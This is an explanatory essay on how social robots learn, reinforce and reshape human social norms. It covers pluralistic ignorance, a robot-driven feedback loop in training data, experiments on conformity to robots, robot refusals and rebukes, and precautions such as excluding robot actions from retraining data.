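Coggins and Steinert do not want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They suggest that developers use co-design, in which the people a robot will affect help design it. In focus groups, developers could ask whether participants truly endorse a norm or follow it because they think their peers expect them to. Coggins and Steinert present this as a preliminary strategy for others to develop.

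To detect pluralistic ignorance, developers would need to ask each person whether they want the norm and how many of the others they think want it. In the earlier example, 35 of 100 employees supported a norm that 80 claimed to support. If all 100 answered honestly, 35 would say they wanted the norm, but their average guess about how many others wanted it might be around 80. The gap would show that employees overestimate support for the norm.

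People who hide their opinions at work may also hide them in a focus group, where they are again among peers. Developers could collect answers anonymously and show the group the totals before the discussion begins. An employee who learned that 64 colleagues shared her dislike of a norm would find it easier to speak.

Even so, people may change their answers during a discussion either because they heard good reasons or because they gave in to a confident colleague. Developers could repeat the anonymous questions a few weeks later to see whether the new answers last. Answers that last would be better evidence of what people endorse, though people can sincerely endorse a flawed norm.

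A hospital has no time in the first week of an epidemic to discuss which norms its robot should follow. It could hold that discussion beforehand and agree on the infection level at which the robot should stop shaking hands and the level at which it should resume.

Discussion is more promising for the robot's voice. Developers could point out the staff's preference for a male voice alongside their company's commitment to equality, and ask them to explain the difference. The staff might then choose another voice or have the robot alternate between several. They could also agree in advance that the robot should not change a female voice because of complaints about it. If the staff kept the male voice, the developers would learn that the commitment was weaker than it seemed.

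Anonymous questions might show that fewer white patients wanted the segregated waiting room than everyone supposed, as O'Gorman found with neighbourhoods. But if most of them did want it, a vote would give segregation a democratic justification. Coggins and Steinert recommend including marginalised groups in the design, but Black patients could take part and still lose the vote, or they might have good reason to fear speaking openly. Coggins and Steinert also refer developers to Rawls's work on justice, as an example of principles that protect people from having to submit to the interests of others. A clinic that took this advice would rule out seating by race before the discussion began and let patients decide things like whether the robot should greet them by name.

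## How robots change the norms they learn from

The norms a clinic chooses for its robot shape what patients and staff see the robot do all day. People learn norms partly by watching one another, and they may learn from watching the robot too. If they do, the robot's next round of training data will include behaviour the robot helped to produce.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the receptionists at a company usually address the man first when a man and a woman arrive together. A robot can keep this norm going in five steps:

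1. The robot learns the norm from records of how the receptionists greet couples.
2. It addresses the man first, in front of staff and visitors.
3. People who see this conclude that the company accepts the practice. New receptionists copy it, and some who were about to drop it carry on.
4. The robot records their greetings.
5. Developers retrain the robot on these records, which show that the norm is still common.

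The third step depends on what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow a norm. A robot can strengthen that belief without changing anyone's opinion of the norm.

Suppose the company has 80 receptionists and 20 robots, and all the robots follow the norm. Each year, four receptionists drop it for their own reasons. The others will drop it once fewer than half of the greeters they see still follow it.

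| Year | Receptionists who follow the norm | Share of people | Share of people and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 55% | 64% |
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 36 | 45% | 56% |
| 3 | 32 | 40% | 52% |
| 4 | 28 | 35% | 48% |

The norm collapses in year 2 if the receptionists count only people, but lasts until year 4 if they count each robot as a person. The robots make the same mistake if they learn from one another's greetings, because in year 2 they record a majority that no longer exists among people.

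The general formula is:

observed share = (1 − r) × p + r × q

Here r is the share of greeters that are robots, p is the share of people who follow the norm, and q is the share of robots that follow it. With r = 0.2 and q = 1, the observed share of greeters following the norm stays at or above half until p drops below 0.375. With r = 0.5, it never drops below half, even if every person has abandoned the norm.

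Robots can also make a stable norm look as if it is declining. If 60% of 80 people thank visitors for waiting and none of 20 robots do, the observed share across the whole group is only 48%.

All of this depends on how much attention people pay to robots. If the receptionists gave each robot a quarter of the weight they give a person, they would see a share of 48% in year 2, and the norm would collapse as early as it would without robots.

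### How a question can weaken a norm

A robot can weaken a norm by seeming willing to break it, even if it never would. Many robots that take spoken commands ask for clarification of an ambiguous command before checking whether it is acceptable. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, gives the example of a robot told to punch "the student" when there are two students. The robot asks whether the speaker means Alice or Bob, and then refuses to punch Alice. But people normally ask only for information they need, so the question implies that the robot is willing to punch one of them.

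Jackson and his adviser, Tom Williams, tested the effect of such questions in two online experiments. In the first, 60 people read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how permissible the robot would think it was. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask, "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" The other 29 read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

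The second experiment used videos of the humanoid robot Pepper, and the command was to knock the computer over. Jackson and Williams analysed the answers of 58 people, 29 in each group.

In both experiments, people who encountered the destructive exchange came to see the damage as more permissible than the control group did. In the video experiment, the two groups' changes differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. Under the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between about 0.49 and 1.60 (the 95% credible interval). The exchange had a similar effect on what people thought the robot would consider permissible.

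The people who watched the videos responded much like those who imagined talking to the robot themselves. This matters for the feedback loop because most people in a lobby are bystanders. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did.

Jackson acknowledges that the human's destructive command, rather than the robot's question, may have changed the ratings, since the control group heard neither. Future experimenters could take the first ratings after the command but before the robot replies. Some participants may also have inferred that these computers were unimportant, which would leave the norm against damaging valuable equipment intact.

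The experiments also did not test whether the change lasted or affected what people did. They are evidence that a robot can alter people's judgement on one occasion, which is much less than changing a community's norm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly argues that a habit carried over from dealing with machines is not by itself an established social practice.

Developers can correct the fault in the software. Jackson and Williams changed a robot's control system so that it checks every possible meaning of an ambiguous command before it replies. In a further experiment with human participants, the change reduced both the misunderstanding about the robot's intentions and the weakening of the norm.

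### When people conform to robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall. Of 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with the three robots. Of 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 did it alone and 22 with the robots. Each participant judged 18 sets of lines, and the actors or robots all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of them.

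The table compares accuracy on those 12 sets with the accuracy of participants who worked alone. On the log-odds scale, zero means no difference and a negative number means participants were less accurate.

| Participants | Difference from working alone (log-odds) | Statistically significant? | Share of wrong answers that matched the group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with people | −1.64 | Yes | 83% |
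| Adults with robots | +0.26 | No | Not reported |
| Children with robots | −0.37 | Yes | 74% |

The children did no worse than the control group when the robots answered correctly, so distraction probably doesn't explain their conformity. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have deferred to the adult who had brought the robots. Robots outside the laboratory have owners too, and a child may treat a school's robot as speaking for the school. The researchers did not test children with human actors, so the results don't show whether children conform less to robots than to people.

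The experiment tested whether people will publicly go along with something they privately reject. Pluralistic ignorance sustains unpopular norms through the same kind of compliance, so the experiment is relevant here even though the length of a line is not a social norm. On this evidence, a group of small robots can pressure children, but not adults, into complying this way.

Later research on adults has been mixed. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites two studies in which people conformed to a group of robots and two in which they did not. This may be partly because people conform for different reasons. They may go along with a group to be accepted (normative conformity) or because they think the group is more likely to be right (informational conformity). According to *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, artificial agents reliably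 produce informational conformity but do not consistently produce normative conformity. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) adds that informational conformity to robots is stronger when the task is very uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions.

If the same holds for norms, robots will most influence people who don't yet know what is expected. An experienced receptionist might ignore the robot's way of greeting couples, while a new employee or a visitor from abroad might copy it.

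A robot's arguments can also make people doubt what they know. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary school students solve a geometry problem with a talking robot. All the students had produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot defended a wrong one. Three students accepted it immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight resisted. The study was exploratory and concerned a fact rather than a norm. It also doesn't show whether a human partner would have persuaded more or fewer students.

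In a related experiment, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors and heard four of them answer before answering themselves. Others first heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system. The researchers report that the voice influenced people about as much as the actors did if it gave reasons, and less if it gave only answers.

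However, their measure of conformity is hard to interpret. The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from the control group's typical answers and counted a small distance as conformity to the voice, even though they had scripted the voice to contradict those typical answers. The experiment also didn't involve a robot.

Robots may change people's manners more easily than their morals. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2013 study in which people conformed more on social norms and matters of decency than on moral norms. The pressure in that study did not come from robots, so the result is only a reason to test robots' influence on everyday norms such as greetings, as well as on moral dilemmas.

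Such tests should record what people do. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played an imitation game with a Nao robot at school and later said they had copied its odd actions more than the videos showed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right.

None of these experiments retrained a robot on the behaviour it had influenced, so they support the third step of the loop but do not test the whole loop. *Robots will dominate the use of our language* (Brandstetter and Bartneck, 2017) used simulation to study robots' influence on language. A simulation can cover many rounds of influence, but its results depend on how readily the simulated people copy robots.

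### New norms around a well-behaved robot

Coggins and Steinert argue that a robot would change norms even if it followed every existing one. They imagine a robot with a good nurse's bedside manner. It respects patients' privacy, touches them only when appropriate and speaks clearly and kindly. But it cannot give medicine, check vital signs or handle an emergency.

Patients who want more painkillers would therefore have to learn to have the robot call a human nurse instead of asking it for them. Nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. They might also have to keep reminding forgetful patients of its limits, and might conclude that it saved them no time.

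A hospital's rules for using a care robot are at first only instructions for using a machine. They become social norms once staff expect one another to follow them and, for example, criticise a colleague who leaves a patient alone with the robot. Coggins and Steinert also expect a broader norm to emerge, that it is acceptable to let robots act as caregivers. Nobody would have to teach the robot this norm, because people could infer it from the hospital's decision to use the robot.

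The nursing case is a thought experiment. It makes a good argument that people will adapt to a robot's limits, since they have to in order to use it safely, but it doesn't measure which norms would emerge or how long they would last. Whether care by robots would be a worse norm is a moral question. Coggins and Steinert think there is good reason to reject that norm because a robot cannot care about anyone, but a patient who would otherwise be alone might disagree.

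There is some evidence that habits from talking to machines can carry over to people. Regular users of voice assistants can start to sound abrupt, according to some reports, because the software responds best to direct commands. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of users said they were rude to their voice assistants. The survey does not show that the habit spreads, since people who are rude to a voice assistant may still be polite to other people.

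### Robots that refuse or rebuke

If a robot's question can weaken a norm, a different reply might strengthen it. Jackson suggests three replies to the command to knock over a computer. The robot could ask, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" It could refuse, explaining that it can't harm laboratory equipment. Or it could rebuke the speaker by saying the request was wrong. A robot can also propose a safer alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared this reply with others in ten written scenarios.

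The reason a robot gives for refusing can mislead people. In an example from Hanson and colleagues, Alice asks a robot to bring her Bob's backpack so she can try to guess his laptop password. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak to carry the backpack, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped.

A robot's tone can also affect norms. Jackson found that how politely a robot refuses a request to break a norm should depend on how serious the breach would be. But Hanson and colleagues point to research suggesting that a robot that closely follows people's expectations of politeness may reinforce sexist stereotypes. For example, if people expect a robot with a female voice to refuse more gently, and it does, the robot could defend one norm while helping to preserve another that its makers want to drop.

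People respond to pressure from robots. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, participants who asked to stop a visual search task kept going for up to 11 minutes when a robot urged them to continue, though they complied less than with a human coach. But obeying a robot for a few minutes is different from accepting a norm. Studies of robot refusals have mostly measured which replies people prefer or how they judge the robot. To find out whether a refusal supports a norm, researchers would have to check whether people follow the norm more often once the robot is gone.

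A robot that rebukes people also gives its makers influence over public morals. People rebuke one another too, but they disagree about what deserves it, and they can change their minds during an argument. A company with 50,000 robots could make them all object to the same remark with one software update.

Defenders of such robots can answer that makers influence norms whatever they do. A robot that obeys an abusive command, or asks for details, may suggest that the command is acceptable. This is a good argument for refusing seriously harmful commands but a weak one for rebuking people over contested matters, because the robot could often do the task or decline it without giving a moral opinion.

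A refusal also controls only what the robot does, whereas a rebuke is meant to change the person. Makers could therefore let robots refuse harmful commands with a short reason, but allow rebukes only for norms that the people who live or work with the robot have approved. They could publish the list of approved norms so that others can challenge it.

### Breaking the loop

The simplest precaution is to leave robots out of the training data. Each robot can tag its own actions in the log so that developers can delete them before retraining. Developers can also delete people's replies to robots, since someone who returns a robot's handshake may only be humouring it. In the company with 80 receptionists, the robots would then record a share of 45% in year 2 and stop addressing the man first. But a robot that spends most of its day greeting people would have little data left.

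Excluding the robots' actions from the count does not remove their influence on people. Suppose 45 of the 80 receptionists follow the norm, but would stop if fewer than 60% of all greeters followed it. All 20 robots follow it too, so the receptionists see 65% and continue. The robots count only people, record 56%, and keep following what looks like a majority norm. Without the robots, the receptionists would have seen 56% and stopped.

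The company could also make clear that the robots' behavior isn't evidence that anyone approves of it. It could send other robots a signal to ignore the behavior when they estimate the norm. It could also post a notice at the desk telling people that the robot's manners are a default setting nobody has endorsed. The notice might help a new employee who is trying to learn what the company expects. It would probably help young children less, since the children in Plymouth conformed to the robots even though they could see that they were robots.

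If a norm seems to be declining, the robot can sometimes avoid taking sides. For instance, it could greet both visitors together and let the receptionists settle the norm among themselves.

To find out how much its robots influence norms, the company would need to measure norms in places without them. It could record how receptionists greet couples in ten lobbies, choose five at random to receive robots, and measure again a year later. Suppose 60% of receptionists in both groups addressed the man first at the start. If the share fell to 40% in the lobbies without robots but only to 55% in those with them, the robots probably kept the share 15 percentage points higher.

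With only ten lobbies, some of the difference could be due to chance. Receptionists who moved between lobbies would also carry habits with them, which could hide part of the robots' effect. The company should take the first measurements before it installs any robots, because once every lobby has one, it will have no lobbies without robots to compare against.
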